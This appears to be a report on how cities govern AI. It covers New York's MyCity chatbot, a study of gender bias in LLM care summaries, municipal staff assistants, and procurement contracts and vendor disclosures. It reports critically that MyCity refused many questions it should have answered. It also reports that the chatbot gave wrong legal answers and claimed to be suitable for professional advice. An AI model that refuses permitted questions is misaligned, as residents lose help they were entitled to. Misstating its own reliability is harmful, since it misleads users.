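New York City kept the chatbot online but added warnings to its web page. The Markup's *Malfunctioning NYC AI Chatbot Still Active* reports that within days the page described the chatbot as a beta product and advised people not to treat its responses as legal or professional advice. When a reporter asked the chatbot whether it was suitable for professional business advice, it still answered yes. A disclaimer on a web page does not affect a model's answers unless someone also adds it to the model's instructions.

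In March 2025, New York City added material from 311, its general information service, to its MyCity chatbot, which then covered far more than business. The New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Office of Technology and Innovation's MyCity System* (2025) found that the chatbot often declined questions it should have answered. When people asked about trash collection, business licenses or cash assistance, it apologized and added, "My knowledge is currently limited to New York City government topics." The technology office had reviewed 48 questions that the chatbot should have answered, and the chatbot had not answered 23 of them, including five about childcare. These 48 questions were not necessarily typical, so the overall failure rate may have been different.

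The auditors also got different results from trivial changes in wording. A question about a summer program for a "5 year old kid" produced a detailed answer, but one about a "kid 5 year old" did not. Writing "nyc" instead of "NYC" could also change the answer. The auditors warned that this could disadvantage people with learning disabilities or limited English. Nobody had decided to serve these residents worse, and a test using only well-written questions would not have revealed the problem.

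Auditors recommended structured tests for such flaws. The technology office rejected the recommendation, saying it already ran them, and supplied a one-page summary of a test from 2023. The office had no plans to take the chatbot out of beta.

New York City had taken down the chatbot by February 4, 2026, after a change of mayor. The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026) reports that a member of Zohran Mamdani's transition team had read the earlier coverage and suggested cutting the chatbot to save money. Mamdani called it "functionally unusable" and put its cost at around half a million dollars. Journalists and an election brought about the closure, after the audit five weeks earlier had failed to persuade the office that ran the chatbot.

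### Factual errors and value choices

The voucher answer was a factual error. The law had already settled the question, so the city did not need to consult anyone about it, and no survey of residents or vote on the chatbot's settings could have made the answer right.

But how many errors to accept is a value choice. Mayor Eric Adams kept the chatbot running while staff worked on it, and his chief adviser compared it to the early days of MapQuest, an online map service that improved over time. Black thought the city should take the chatbot down if it could not run it responsibly and accurately. They disagreed about whether the first users should bear the consequences of mistakes so that later users could have a better service. The disclaimer also left business owners to check every answer themselves.

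Refusals create a similar dilemma. Suppose a chatbot gets 100 questions, answers 90 and gets 9 wrong. After the city makes it more cautious, it answers only 60 and gets 2 wrong. The change prevents 7 false answers, but 23 people who would have received a correct answer now get none. That might be an improvement for questions about eviction, but probably not for questions about trash collection.

The city and its auditors disagreed about how to count errors. The technology office claimed more than 95 percent accuracy, but it based that figure only on the questions recorded in one of its categories. The auditors used all questions asked and calculated weekly rates of 84.8 to 92.7 percent for August 2025. When the office marked an answer as having "room for improvement," it also did not count that answer against the chatbot.

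The auditors' and the office's figures for user satisfaction were further apart. In July and August 2025 people asked more than 2,200 questions, and 70 people rated the response, 50 of them negatively. The auditors divided 50 by 70 and reported 71 percent dissatisfaction. The office put negative feedback at around 2.25 percent, which is roughly 50 divided by 2,200. That method treats everyone who gave no rating as satisfied. The auditors' figure may overstate dissatisfaction, because annoyed users may be more likely to leave a rating. Neither figure measures how many people acted on a wrong answer.

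### Summaries of social care records

A writing assistant can be biased without making any factual errors. In social care, for example, some tools summarize years of case notes, and a care manager may rely on the summary when deciding how soon someone needs help.

Rickman (2025), in *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care*, tested whether such summaries differ for men and women. The study used real descriptions of 617 older people's needs, which social workers in a London local authority wrote between 2010 and 2020. Rickman created a male and a female version of each record that were otherwise the same, leaving out records where a swap would not make sense, such as those mentioning a mastectomy. Four models then summarized every version at six length settings, producing 29,616 summaries. The models were BART and T5, both from 2019, and Meta's Llama 3 and Google's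 Gemma, both from 2024.

Llama 3 showed no significant gender differences on any of the study's measures, while Gemma showed the most. Gemma used physical health terms 15,065 times for men and 14,391 times for women, a difference of about 5 percent. It used mental health terms 3,623 times for men and 3,351 times for women, a difference of about 8 percent. It also used "unable" 373 times for men and 276 times for women, and "complex" 167 times for men and 105 times for women.

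These average differences are modest, but some individual pairs differed widely. In one pair, the summary for an 84-year-old man living alone mentioned a complex medical history, poor mobility and no care package. When the same record was for a woman, the summary described her as "independent and able to maintain her personal care" despite her limitations. In another pair, the man's summary listed delirium, a chest infection and Covid-19, which the woman's summary called "health complications".

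Few of these differences came from false statements. Rickman searched the summaries for 54 medical terms and found only 18 cases, across all four models, of a diagnosis that was not in the original. Gemma had mostly left things out of the women's summaries. A fact-checker could approve both the man's and the woman's summaries, yet a care manager could conclude from them that the man needed help sooner. Any short summary has to omit something, and choosing what to omit involves a judgement about what matters.

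The study did not measure whether the summaries changed anyone's care. It also used short records, and Llama 3 itself produced the swapped versions, although Rickman checked that their sentences and word counts matched. The bigger limitation for a council today is the age of the models. Finding bias in Gemma but not in Llama 3 does not show that Google's current models are biased or that Meta's are fair.

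Other studies show why a council cannot rely on a model's general reputation. *Evaluating and addressing demographic disparities in medical large language models*, a 2025 review, reports that 15 of 16 studies that looked for gender bias found it, though many of those studies also used older models. Rickman cites research that found more gender bias in Llama 3 when it summarized Wikipedia content, so the same model can do well on one task and badly on another. *Sex and gender in digital mental health*, a 2026 commentary, concludes that choosing a model is a clinical decision. In a council, an IT buyer or a vendor who has never worked in social care may make that choice. Rickman published the study's code, so a council could run the same test on the model it plans to use.

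### How reliably instructions change the answers

The system prompt is the easiest layer to change, since anyone with access can rewrite a sentence. The MyCity case provides some evidence of how well such changes work. Shortly after the first investigation, reporters got an answer on withholding rent that described the chatbot as "not a lawyer", wording they had not seen before. Someone had probably changed its instructions. But in the same week the chatbot still recommended itself for professional advice, so any new caution did not carry over to a closely related question.

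The topic limit was unreliable too. The chatbot declined a question about business trash as outside its scope, then answered it in detail when the auditors asked again. The audit does not establish whether this limit came from the system prompt, a filter or a failed search. An official who had read only the written rule would have expected an answer both times.

Some of this inconsistency comes from a setting called temperature, which controls how much chance affects the choice of each word. A low temperature makes answers to an identical question more alike but not more accurate, so a chatbot can still give the same wrong answer every time. Even at a low temperature, "nyc" and "NYC" may lead to different responses.

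Changing how a model weighs competing considerations is harder to verify than changing its topics. Suppose a council adds an instruction to Gemma to describe men's and women's needs equally fully. Staff can't tell from one summary whether the instruction worked, because a biased summary may still look reasonable. They would have to summarize pairs of gender-swapped records with and without the instruction, then compare the gaps between the men's and women's summaries. If the gap in the use of mental health terms fell from 8 percent to 1 percent, the instruction would have helped on that measure, but staff would still need to check what else had changed.

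The same approach works for the voucher question. Staff can word the question in many ways, including with spelling mistakes and in other languages, and count the wrong answers before and after each change to the prompt or the model. They need many attempts, because a chatbot that is wrong 3 percent of the time still has about a one in twenty chance of passing 100 independent tests without an error. MyCity received about 2,200 questions in two months, so a 3 percent error rate would mean about 66 wrong answers.

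### Buying an assistant or running one

Most of the layers are easier to inspect if the city runs the assistant itself. In the German district of Bergstraße, about 1,100 employees use Business GPT, a Telekom MMS product, according to Behörden Spiegel's *KI im Amt* (2026). Munich developed its own staff assistant, MUCGPT. *KI in München* (Jaumann, 2025) lists it among a dozen of the city's AI projects, alongside tools that count trees and anonymize images.

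openCode's *MUCGPT* (2026), an entry in a catalog of public-sector software, describes the controls. Employees can write their own system instructions, adjust the temperature and save these settings as a custom assistant. Administrators can provide assistants for everyone that employees cannot edit. Munich can therefore set one approved way of answering certain requests, or leave it to each employee. Custom assistants stay in the employee's browser, however, which is good for privacy but means the city has no central record of the instructions in them. Two employees handling similar letters could be using quite different rules.

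Running an assistant can be fairly cheap. *KI nachhaltig in der Stadt verankern* (2025), a paper by Landeshauptstadt München for the city council, estimated that MUCGPT would cost €84,000 to run in 2026, including €57,600 for the city's own IT service. It also projected savings of €97,450 that year, but stated that such figures rested entirely on expert estimates. These amounts exclude the original development work, which a smaller city might not have the engineers to do.

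Munich's elected councillors can also ask the city's own developers for changes. In June 2026 the Social Democratic group requested speech input, partly for employees who have difficulty typing. Six weeks later the city's head of IT replied that the developers had already written the feature and published the code, and that she expected to introduce it by the end of the year within the existing budget (Dornheim, 2026, *Spracheingabefunktion für MUCGPT schnellstmöglich implementieren*). Bergstraße would have to ask its vendor for such a change, and the vendor could decline.

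Munich still depends on developers for its language models. Another Landeshauptstadt München paper lists measures against gender bias in the city's AI, including diverse training data and checks of historical data. The city can apply these to models it trains, but not to a language model a company has already trained. It would have to test MUCGPT's output instead, as Rickman did. Being able to switch models helps only if the city knows which performs better on its own work.

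A city that builds its own assistant still has to use vendors' AI in other software. Munich's council paper notes that more and more of the software the city buys contains AI that it cannot separate from the product. The city therefore sets requirements for how this AI handles data. These protect residents' information but do not determine what a built-in assistant emphasizes or refuses to answer.

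Outside vendors may have built a chatbot that carries a city's name. New York's technology office planned to develop the MyCity portal in-house, but it lacked the staff and hired about 50 vendors. Munich has been more cautious in using AI with residents than with employees. It offers residents an AI-supported search, but for legal reasons it has held back individualized AI help and automated processing of applications.

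According to Interoperable Europe, Vienna's internal platform, WienKI, lets employees choose among models from several developers and adds ready-made functions. One function rewrites text in gender-neutral language. This is a value choice, since some residents would welcome it and others would object, but employees can at least see it named on the screen. A vendor could put the same preference in a hidden system prompt, and employees might not realize that anyone had chosen it.

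Small towns may get the benefits of a publicly run assistant without developing one. Ansfelden in Austria is the first municipal partner to use Linz GPT, the neighboring city's assistant, according to Tips' *Ansfelden holt künstliche Intelligenz ins Stadtamt*. Landry (2026), in *Kamloops city staff build their own AI chatbot*, reports that staff in Kamloops, British Columbia, built a chatbot and that the city is considering whether it could sell it to other municipalities. A town that bought it would rely on another local government instead of a company. The town would still need to find out which topics Kamloops had excluded, which documents the chatbot used and whether the town could change either, because its residents cannot vote in Kamloops.

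## How purchasing routes and contract terms decide who controls a setting

When a city buys an AI system, the contract usually determines whether staff can change a setting themselves, must ask the vendor, or have no say. Some purchasing routes let the city negotiate that contract. Through others, an employee clicks to accept the vendor's standard terms, and the vendor keeps control of nearly every setting.

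Johnson, Dotan and five co-authors describe their study of seven US cities as the first empirical research on how purchasing practices shape cities' decisions about AI. Between December 2023 and June 2024, they interviewed 19 city employees for 60 to 90 minutes each. Sixteen worked in IT or innovation departments. The researchers asked interviewees to describe a typical AI purchase and explain how it differed from buying other technology. They also read the cities' purchasing handbooks, AI policies and contract templates when they could get them. Five of the seven cities could not develop AI themselves.

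### A competitive purchase, step by step

A competitive purchase has roughly six steps. The city plans the purchase, publishes a request for proposals that states its needs and invites competing offers from vendors, scores the offers, signs a contract, tests the system and monitors it in use. The city can add a requirement about values at any step, but doing so gets harder as the purchase goes on.

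In the planning step, the housing department that wants a repairs tool has to say what problem it is trying to solve. "Too many open requests" and "vulnerable tenants wait too long" lead to different tools. Some cities in the study assess a system's risks at this point, before picking a vendor, using only a statement of the system's purpose.

The request for proposals is the best place to ask for control over the ranking, because a city generally has to judge offers by the criteria it published. Open Contracting Partnership (2026), a nonprofit that works on government purchasing, advises buyers to ask for outcomes, such as "Reduce documentation time by 40%," instead of features, such as voice-to-text software. This leaves vendors free to find a better method, but the city must choose the outcome carefully. A vendor whose payment depends on halving the number of open repair requests has a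 strong incentive to put the $40 window latch first and the boiler last. The city could prevent this by adding another outcome, such as restoring heat within 24 hours in 95 percent of cases.

Even when a city's request asks for a ranking that staff can change, the city's scoring can favor a product without one. Suppose the city gives up to 40 points for price, 50 for features and 10 for letting staff change the ranking. Product A gets 40, 46 and 0, for a total of 86. Product B costs more but has an adjustable ranking, and gets 30, 43 and 10, for a total of 83. The city buys product A and cannot change how it ranks tenants. If the request had made an adjustable ranking mandatory, product A would have been disqualified whatever its price.

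The contract then has to include what the vendor offered. If a salesperson demonstrated an adjustable ranking but the contract does not mention it, the vendor may charge for it later or remove it. Johnson, Silva and Heidari (2025), in *Want Accountable AI in Government?*, note that some but not all cities require the council to approve every contract in a public meeting.

Once the system is running, a city can enforce only what it can measure. One city in the interview study bought an AI system that detects gunshots. The vendor did not share any performance evaluations or explain how to do one, so city staff invented their own measures. Seven of the 19 interviewees thought monitoring and audits should be the vendor's job. That would save the city work, but a vendor has little reason to report that its product performs badly.

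### Routes that skip the negotiation

Many AI tools never go through these steps. Local purchasing laws let employees buy things below a certain price at their own discretion, often with a government credit card. "We subscribe to a mountain of stuff on our credit cards," one city's chief data officer told the researchers. An experienced IT purchaser said the vast majority of their software cost too little to need a request for proposals.

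A tool's price is a poor guide to how much it affects residents. If a city's limit were $10,000, a social services department could buy 20 subscriptions to a writing assistant at $30 a month each, or $7,200 a year, without asking anyone. Its staff could use the assistant to summarize thousands of case records. No city buyer or lawyer would have read the terms, and the vendor would have little reason to negotiate over such a small sale. The researchers found that in such cases, cities accept the vendor's terms of service unchanged.

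Free tools also bypass review, as with the Pennsylvania municipal staff who used personal accounts for work. Donations can be more serious. Johnson and colleagues describe how the New Orleans police used software donated by the company Palantir to decide where to send officers. Because the city paid nothing, the deal did not trigger its usual checks, such as debate and approval by the city council. Council members did not know the partnership existed, and the public learned of it only in 2018.

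A city can also join a contract that another government has already negotiated, which officials call piggybacking. A contract in the City of Santa Ana's public records lets other public bodies buy on the same terms and at the same prices if the vendor agrees in writing. The city that joins saves months of work and often gets a lower price, but it usually accepts the contract unchanged because renegotiating would use up most of the time saved. If the government that negotiated the contract never asked for a right to change settings, a city that joins on the same terms won't have that right either.

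*How State Governments Should Purchase AI* (Kim and Kesari, 2026) analyzed more than 600 state AI contracts and found that over four in five went through one shared purchasing program, NASPO ValuePoint. States can add their own terms when they join. For example, an amendment in the City of Santa Ana's records shows that one state replaced the generative AI section of its addendum to a shared Hewlett Packard Enterprise contract. A city that buys through its state gets the AI terms the state wrote, which may be better than those it could have negotiated alone.

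A city can acquire AI without purchasing it, because vendors add AI features to software the city already uses, sometimes without telling anyone. One city in the study stopped paying for the video-call service Zoom because staff were uncomfortable with its AI notetaker. Other cities struggled to switch off AI features in essential office software. *Procuring Public-Sector AI* (Eslami, Heidari and colleagues, 2025), a guide for local governments by the same research team, advises cities to require notice of new AI features and a way to opt out of them.

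Cities acquire most AI outside the formal process, according to the interview study. This is plausible, but it rests on interviews with 19 people, not a count of purchases. City employees may not know what AI their own city has bought. One told the researchers that their city had never bought anything related to AI, while colleagues said it had.

### AI reviews by IT offices

Better contract templates do not help when nobody negotiates a contract, so three of the seven cities set up a separate AI review. An employee who wants a new tool fills in a form or opens a support ticket, and IT staff assess the risks and may ask the vendor for changes. Eslami and colleagues report that employees in one city need this approval before they use any AI system for work, even a free one. The city keeps a list of approved tools so that staff do not have to request approval again.

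In San José, California, the Digital Privacy Office sorts requests by risk. Kim and Kesari report that the office approves low-risk systems quickly. For high-risk ones, it assesses the likely effects on residents and has the vendor fill in an AI FactSheet, a form about the product. Privacy and cybersecurity staff then review the answers, and testing and monitoring follow. San José runs this process without a dedicated budget line, but a small town may have no privacy staff to assign to it.

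Who takes part in the review affects which problems get noticed. When the public safety department in Tempe, Arizona, wanted a computer vision tool, the IT reviewers invited the city's chief diversity officer to join them. Together they discussed the risks of police use and worked out restrictions to prevent misuse. An IT office working alone might have checked the software's security without considering whom the police would watch.

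A review gives the city little control if the reviewer cannot stop the purchase. Rebecca, an IT leader given that name in the interview study, asked a vendor for basic information about its model's performance, and the vendor said it was proprietary. That answer was unacceptable under her city's AI policy, so she rejected the product. In other cities, reviewers could not block a purchase, and many purchases went ahead even though the vendor had not met the city's standards.

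Rebecca got her authority from the city council, which had adopted the policy. She said this gave her leverage with both colleagues and vendors, because neither could simply refuse to take part. The council therefore influenced purchases it never voted on. In a city that makes hundreds of small software purchases a year, one vote to adopt such a policy probably gives the council more influence than a rule that sends it every large contract.

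Reviews still depend on someone reporting the tool. One city built its review into the online system that handles all its purchases, so staff there were fairly confident of catching everything. In most of the other cities, IT staff heard about a purchase only after the formal process had begun.

### Weak bargaining power

The interviewees described many cases of vendors refusing to cooperate. Some vendors would not fill in forms about their product or say whether they would train their models on the city's data. Three interviewees asked for accuracy figures for different demographic groups and did not receive them. Amsterdam could calculate how often Smart Check wrongly flagged people of different nationalities because it owned the model and the test results. A city that buys a similar product and cannot get these figures has no way to choose between measures of fairness or set one.

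Disclosure helps when the city can act on it. One vendor disclosed the limits of its self-flying drones, and the city then wrote its rules to keep the drones out of places where they were less accurate. But staff often did not know how to interpret vendors' answers. A privacy specialist said her department asked vendors for a statistical measure of accuracy without knowing what value would be good enough. Another team bought a chatbot without discussing false answers with the vendor. New York's MyCity chatbot shows the risk, since it gave business owners wrong answers about the law.

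The study has clear limits. The researchers found the first four cities through their own professional contacts, who introduced them to three more. Ten interviewees worked in cities with more than 500,000 residents and only three in cities with fewer than 200,000, although most local governments are far smaller than that. Small towns probably have even less bargaining power. The researchers did not interview any vendors, so the accounts of refusals come only from the cities. A vendor might, for example, have refused to share details because they belonged to the developer of the underlying model. Most of these cities had only just started to change their practices when the interviews took place, so the reviews may work better or worse now.

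### What each contract term does

A city that can negotiate needs several kinds of contract terms. The European Commission's *Model contractual clauses for the public procurement of High-Risk AI* (2025) give a detailed example of each. Public bodies can choose to attach this template to their main purchase agreement. The Commission calls the clauses a work in progress and not an official position. In the EU's AI Act, the "high-risk" category covers many systems that affect people's rights or safety.

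| Function | What the EU clauses require | What the city still has to add |
|---|---|---|
| Changing a setting | The supplier documents what the system optimizes and how its parameters matter. Staff can override a result or stop the system. | A right to change the parameters |
| Model updates | The supplier reassesses the system and updates the documents after a "substantial modification". | Notice before the change, and notice of smaller changes |
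| Testing before acceptance | The supplier tests the system against measures and pass marks set in advance, and does so in the city's own environment if asked. | The measures and pass marks |
| Logs | The system records events automatically, and the supplier hands over its logs when the contract ends. | Access during the contract, for which there is an optional clause |
| Audit | The city can audit once a year or after a substantial modification, and the supplier must fix any defects. | Money for the auditor |
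| Repair | The supplier must act immediately when it has reason to think the system breaks the clauses. | A deadline in days |
| Exit | The supplier hands over the city's data in a common file format. | A right to leave early |

A change counts as a substantial modification only if the supplier's first assessment did not foresee it and it either affects compliance with the clauses or alters the system's purpose. This definition leaves a large gap, because a supplier that planned from the start to retrain its model every month could do so without triggering a new assessment, even if each version flagged somewhat different people.

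Access to logs matters most during a dispute. Suppose a tenant complains in March, with two years left on the contract, that the repairs tool left her request waiting for six weeks. The city needs to see then how the tool ranked her request. If the city left the optional access clause out of the contract, it would have to argue that it needs the log to check whether the supplier is complying.

The city pays its own auditor whatever the audit finds. It normally also pays the supplier a reasonable fee for its time, unless the audit finds that the supplier failed to meet its obligations. The city can publish the auditor's conclusions, which may worry a supplier with many government customers more than the cost of repairs.

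The right to end a contract helps a government enforce the other terms. Open Contracting Partnership recommends a short first term, renewal based on results and a clause that lets the government end the contract with 60 to 90 days' notice. State governments often sign long contracts instead. Those that Kim and Kesari analyzed lasted seven years on average. A city that signed a seven-year contract in 2019 would be bound until 2026 by terms written before chatbots like ChatGPT existed.

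Everett, Washington, negotiated strong terms for repairs in its *Govstream Service Agreement* (2026), a two-year, $460,000 contract with the software company Govstream. Under the city's *AI Supplemental Terms*, which are part of the contract, Govstream must immediately stop using any AI feature if the city asks. If the city decides, at its sole discretion, that a feature does not adequately support its AI policies and principles, Govstream has 30 days to fix the feature, limit it or replace it with something that does not use AI. The definition of an AI incident includes giving false information, so MyCity's wrong answer about housing vouchers would have counted as one.

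These terms let Everett reject a setting but not choose a new one. If the city objected to how a feature ranked applications, Govstream could propose a different ranking, and the city could only accept it or keep the feature off. This is still much more control than a city gets from standard terms of service.

The City of Everett gave up more control over its data. Elsewhere in the contract, it lets Govstream use information about the city's data, including what residents and staff type in and what the AI produces, to improve its products. The company can keep doing this after the contract ends, and can sell the data in aggregated or anonymized form. The data clause applies "notwithstanding anything to the contrary", but the AI terms also override any conflicting part of the agreement, so lawyers would have to work out which applies if the two conflicted.

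Terms about fairness are rare in state AI contracts. Kim and Kesari classified 3,771 provisions from 215 AI contracts in California, Florida and Utah. They labeled 77 percent as standard legal language, 5.3 percent as transparency provisions and 2.4 percent as fairness and accountability provisions. That last group has about 90 provisions, fewer than one for every two contracts. However, the share of provisions is a poor measure of their strength, since a single sentence gives Everett the right to switch off a feature.

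### Two sets of model terms

US cities can start from the Vendor Agreement, a set of AI terms that a city can attach to an ordinary contract. It was among the first templates that the GovAI Coalition (2024), a network of government agencies, published in March 2024. According to the City of San José's *Government AI Coalition* page, the network began after San José asked companies in 2023 about privacy and data use in their products and they hesitated to answer. Staff found that other governments had the same problem, and about 50 agencies met that November.

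Johnson, Dotan and colleagues report that the Vendor Agreement requires vendors to have a plan for AI incidents, remedy any that occur and give the city a way to monitor and audit the system. These duties mostly apply after the vendor has built the product, while the EU clauses also cover how a supplier builds its system. For example, the supplier must examine its training data for bias and explain its main design choices, including what the system optimizes and which trade-offs the supplier made. Mulligan and Bamberger wanted governments to have this kind of information about the policy choices in a system.

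But the EU clauses leave an important value judgement to the supplier. They require the risks that remain after all safeguards to be acceptable, and the supplier judges whether they are. If Amsterdam had bought Smart Check under these terms, the vendor could have decided how many wrongful investigations were tolerable, unless the city had set its own limit. A city can set such a limit on the template's blank page for required accuracy levels. If it leaves that page vague, the decision stays with the supplier.

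The high-risk clauses may also apply to few purchases. The 2025 version replaced a 2023 draft (Naves, *Proposal for standard contractual clauses for the procurement of Artificial Intelligence*). The European Commission's *Updated EU AI model contractual clauses* also describes a light version for systems that are not high-risk, which buyers can adapt to their needs. Before the AI Act was final, Sanchez-Graells warned in *No meaningful progress on EU model clauses for AI procurement* that most AI purchases would fall under the light version, and that providers might understate their systems' risks to avoid the heavier duties. A general information chatbot such as MyCity would probably not count as high-risk, although its errors could lead a tenant to lose their home.

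### A clause that fixes a threshold

Judging by these descriptions, neither template specifies who may change a threshold. A city buying a tool that selects welfare applications for investigation could write the following clause itself.

> The system flags an application only if its score is 0.70 or higher. Only the city's director of social services may change this number. The director must publish the reason and inform the city council 14 days before the change takes effect. The supplier must make the change on the date the director sets, without charge. Before installing a new version of the model, the supplier must run the old and new versions on the city's test cases and report how many people in each group each version flags. The supplier may install the new version only with the director's written consent. If the director refuses, the supplier must keep the old version running for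 12 months, and the city may end the contract without penalty. The system must record every change, its date and who approved it.

Even if the contract fixes the threshold, retraining the model can change how many people the city investigates and who they are. Suppose the old model gives 80 of 1,000 test applications a score of 0.70 or higher. The supplier retrains it, scores rise slightly, and 120 applications now reach 0.70, so the city investigates 40 more people. The new model could also flag a different group of 80 people, with more parents or more women. The clause therefore requires a comparison by group before every update.

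The city also has to decide who can change the threshold. A director can correct a bad threshold within weeks, whereas a council that meets once a month may need longer. But a director under pressure to save money might lower the threshold to catch more errors, which would also lead to more honest applicants being investigated. The 14 days' notice is a compromise, since it gives council members time to object. A city that trusts its director less could require a council vote for any change that increases the number of people investigated.

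Vendors cannot always agree to this. A company that trained its own scoring model can keep an old version running, though it may charge for this. But a chatbot vendor that uses another developer's model cannot promise 12 months if the developer might withdraw the model sooner. In that case, the city could ask for notice as soon as the vendor hears of the change, time to run its own tests and the right to end the contract. Open Contracting Partnership's *Contract clauses* warns that unrealistic demands can prolong negotiations or make them fail, and that even a very strict contract does not remove the risk.

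### Whether buying together gives cities leverage

A vendor may find it harder to ignore hundreds of cities than one. The GovAI Coalition has grown quickly. *San Jose moves GovAI coalition into non-profit model* (Andrews, 2026) reports that by April 2026 it had more than 3,000 members from over 900 agencies, and that San José's council had approved its conversion into an independent nonprofit. Kim and Kesari add that a principle negotiated by one government could carry over to a company's other products, because the same large companies sell to many governments. The coalition also keeps vendors off its procurement committee.

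However, most of the cities in the interview study planned to use only the items in the coalition's templates that seemed most important to them. This can be sensible, since a grammar checker does not need the same audit terms as a tool that ranks families for housing. But it weakens the leverage cities gain by asking for the same terms. If a vendor knows that half of its customers dropped the audit clause, it can tell the next city that the clause is not standard. A shared template works best when cities agree on a few terms that none of them will give up.

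Sharing documents is also different from buying together. The GovAI Coalition (2025) counted more than 100 contracts that members had submitted for others to join. The coalition had set an early committee the more modest goal of up to three cooperative purchasing agreements on its registry within 12 months. These figures measure activity, but they don't show how often a vendor accepted a term from the group that it had refused to a single city, which would be the real test of leverage.

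Joining a shared contract can increase or reduce a city's control, depending on who negotiated it. If a large city wins the right to set thresholds and 40 towns join its contract, the towns gain a right that few of them could have won alone. But if the large city forgets to ask for that right, the towns do not get it either, and the vendor can cite all 41 customers as satisfied without it.

The law can also limit cooperation. Portland's purchasing staff advised that vetting AI vendors could be illegal in Oregon because of rules on transparency and fairness to vendors, according to a comment the GovAI Coalition recorded in its answers to public questions. Those rules are meant to stop officials from favoring a company before others can compete. Oregon cities may have to publish the same requirements separately instead of agreeing on a list of acceptable vendors.

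A large city can also set a default in its own favor, much as vendors do with their products, by putting AI terms in its standard contracts. The San Francisco Office of Contract Administration's *Standard City contract and grant agreement templates* have included new provisions on AI since January 2026. Staff no longer have to remember to add these terms, and a vendor that objects has to ask for their removal.

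### Buying AI in the United Kingdom

British councils also rely mainly on outside suppliers. *Procurement of AI and data-driven systems in local government*, a project by the Ada Lovelace Institute, an independent research institute, treats the purchase as an opportunity for councils and companies to discuss how a system could affect a community before anyone uses it. The institute set out to map existing guidance and laws and find gaps in the ethical guidance they give councils. It then planned to work with people involved in purchasing on how to apply ethical principles.

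Many councils may never have that opportunity, because they added Microsoft Copilot to existing contracts without a new competition in which to ask about its settings. In June 2026, Lepper (2026) reported in *Information watchdog to publish guidance for councils on procuring AI* that the Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data protection regulator, had committed to a resource on buying ready-made AI tools that run in the cloud. It would help public bodies and smaller businesses check whether a product meets data protection requirements.

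Such guidance would address who sees residents' data and what a supplier may do with it. Those settings are important, and the guidance would help a small council without a specialist lawyer. But a tool that protects personal data perfectly can still rank the boiler last. A council that wants to influence the ranking would have to write that into the contract or find a product that lets its own staff choose.

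## What vendors and cities write down

A council that wants to change how a product ranks things first has to find out how it ranks them now. It can look in an AI FactSheet, a form on which a vendor describes its product while a city is considering buying it, or in an algorithm register, a public list in which a government describes the algorithms it uses. Either could show residents which values a system applies by default, who chose them and why.

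### The AI FactSheet

The template, the GovAI Coalition's *FactSheet for AI Systems*, has 23 open questions. Most concern the technology, such as what data the vendor used to train the model, how it tested the product and what biases the product has. Two requests directly concern control, requiring vendors to describe "all configuration options and default settings" of any feature that customers can adjust, and to state whether customers can keep the current model when a new one comes out.

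In San José, vendors fill in a form called a FactSheet before the city approves a purchase. Under the City of San José's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Policy* (2024), the department handling the purchase must make vendors disclose any use of AI and must obtain technical documents, such as a FactSheet, if the city's digital privacy officer requests them. Under the City of San José's *AI Handbook* (2024), the officer rates a system's risk mainly by how much harm it could do and whether people can opt out of it. If the system needs a full review, the department that wants it completes a separate form on its likely impact. When the city invites competing offers, the bidders fill in FactSheets too. Once the city approves a system, it publishes the FactSheet and the impact form online.

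Wordly's *AI FactSheet* describes a product that transcribes and translates speech at live events. The company discloses a bias toward masculine pronouns when the product translates from a language without grammatical gender into one that has it. At a council meeting, the product might therefore translate a remark about a doctor of unstated sex as a remark about a man. Wordly lists no default settings, so a city cannot tell from the form whether it can change the pronouns. The company also writes that customers have "no need to opt into improvements", which does not make clear whether they can refuse an update.

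Unlike the coalition's template, an older San José form included a question about what the model optimizes for. LYT, whose software helps buses get green lights, answered that its model minimizes the error in predicting when a bus will reach an intersection. The City of San José's *AI System review* adds the city's reasons for approving the software: a 2019 pilot suggested it could cut bus travel times by more than 15 percent, the training data had little room for human bias, and staff would soon be able to follow the results in real time. Residents can check this reasoning against later travel times. However, a green light for a bus can make pedestrians and other drivers wait longer, and neither LYT nor the city wrote down how much delay would be acceptable.

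### What 39 completed forms contained

Hundreds of vendors and more than 300 public bodies have used the FactSheet. *Disclosure or Marketing?* (Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) examines how much it reveals. The study draws on 39 forms that vendors had submitted to the coalition by October 2025, and on 60- to 90-minute interviews with nine people who work for vendors and ten who work for public agencies.

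Two researchers scored the forms independently, then settled their disagreements. They used a rubric from the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital rights nonprofit. The rubric gives 1 point for little or no relevant information, 2 for partial information and 3 for specific information. These examples come from real forms.

| Score | Training data | Performance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The vendor of an object-detection tool collected its data with "proprietary methods". | A staff chatbot shows "high accuracy" in internal tests. |
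| 2 | A chatbot vendor uses web pages that its government customers have published. | A staff chatbot's answers are correct and relevant 79.5 percent of the time. |
| 3 | The vendor of a writing assistant uses a random sample of text from free personal accounts, with identifying details removed. | No vendor scored 3. |

Vendors did best at describing what their product was for, with 16 of 39 forms getting full marks on intended use and its limits. Twenty-two forms disclosed little or nothing about training data, and 10 gave partial information. Twenty-one forms reported no performance results, though 18 of those mentioned a measure. No vendor reported a test on a public dataset, so a city could not use the forms to compare two products on the same questions.

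An accuracy figure can be hard to use if a city doesn't know what the vendor tested. If a chatbot's answers are correct and relevant 79.5 percent of the time, about one in five is wrong or irrelevant, but the city also needs to know whether the questions were about employment law or how to book a meeting room. The detailed answer about training data is more useful. An official who uses that writing assistant through a free personal account, as some in Pennsylvania did with their AI tools, would learn from it that the vendor may train on the official's drafts.

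The scores measure how much vendors disclosed, not whether it was true. The coalition's reviewers mainly check whether a form is complete. The vendors in the sample had also chosen to work with a group that promotes disclosure, so other vendors may disclose less.

The rubric did not score default settings separately, so the study does not show how often vendors disclose them. A vendor could get full marks for explaining what its repairs tool is for and when not to use it, without mentioning that the default setting ranks repairs by cost.

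### Why vendors hold back

Vendors told Kuehnert and colleagues that they feared their competitors would read the answers. Anyone can request a US public agency's records, and one vendor assumed that whatever it wrote would become public this way. Another would not describe its methods because "that's our edge". Vendors had reason to expect disclosure, since the GovAI Coalition's *AI FactSheet for Third Party Systems*, an earlier template, warned that the coalition might publish the answers. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) describes a vendor that would not share its accuracy figure even with an agency comparing translation products.

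Other vendors did not have the information, because a company that builds its chatbot on another developer's model often cannot find out what data the developer used. Several interviewees suggested letting vendors choose a common model from a list instead of describing it, which would save time but add no information about the model.

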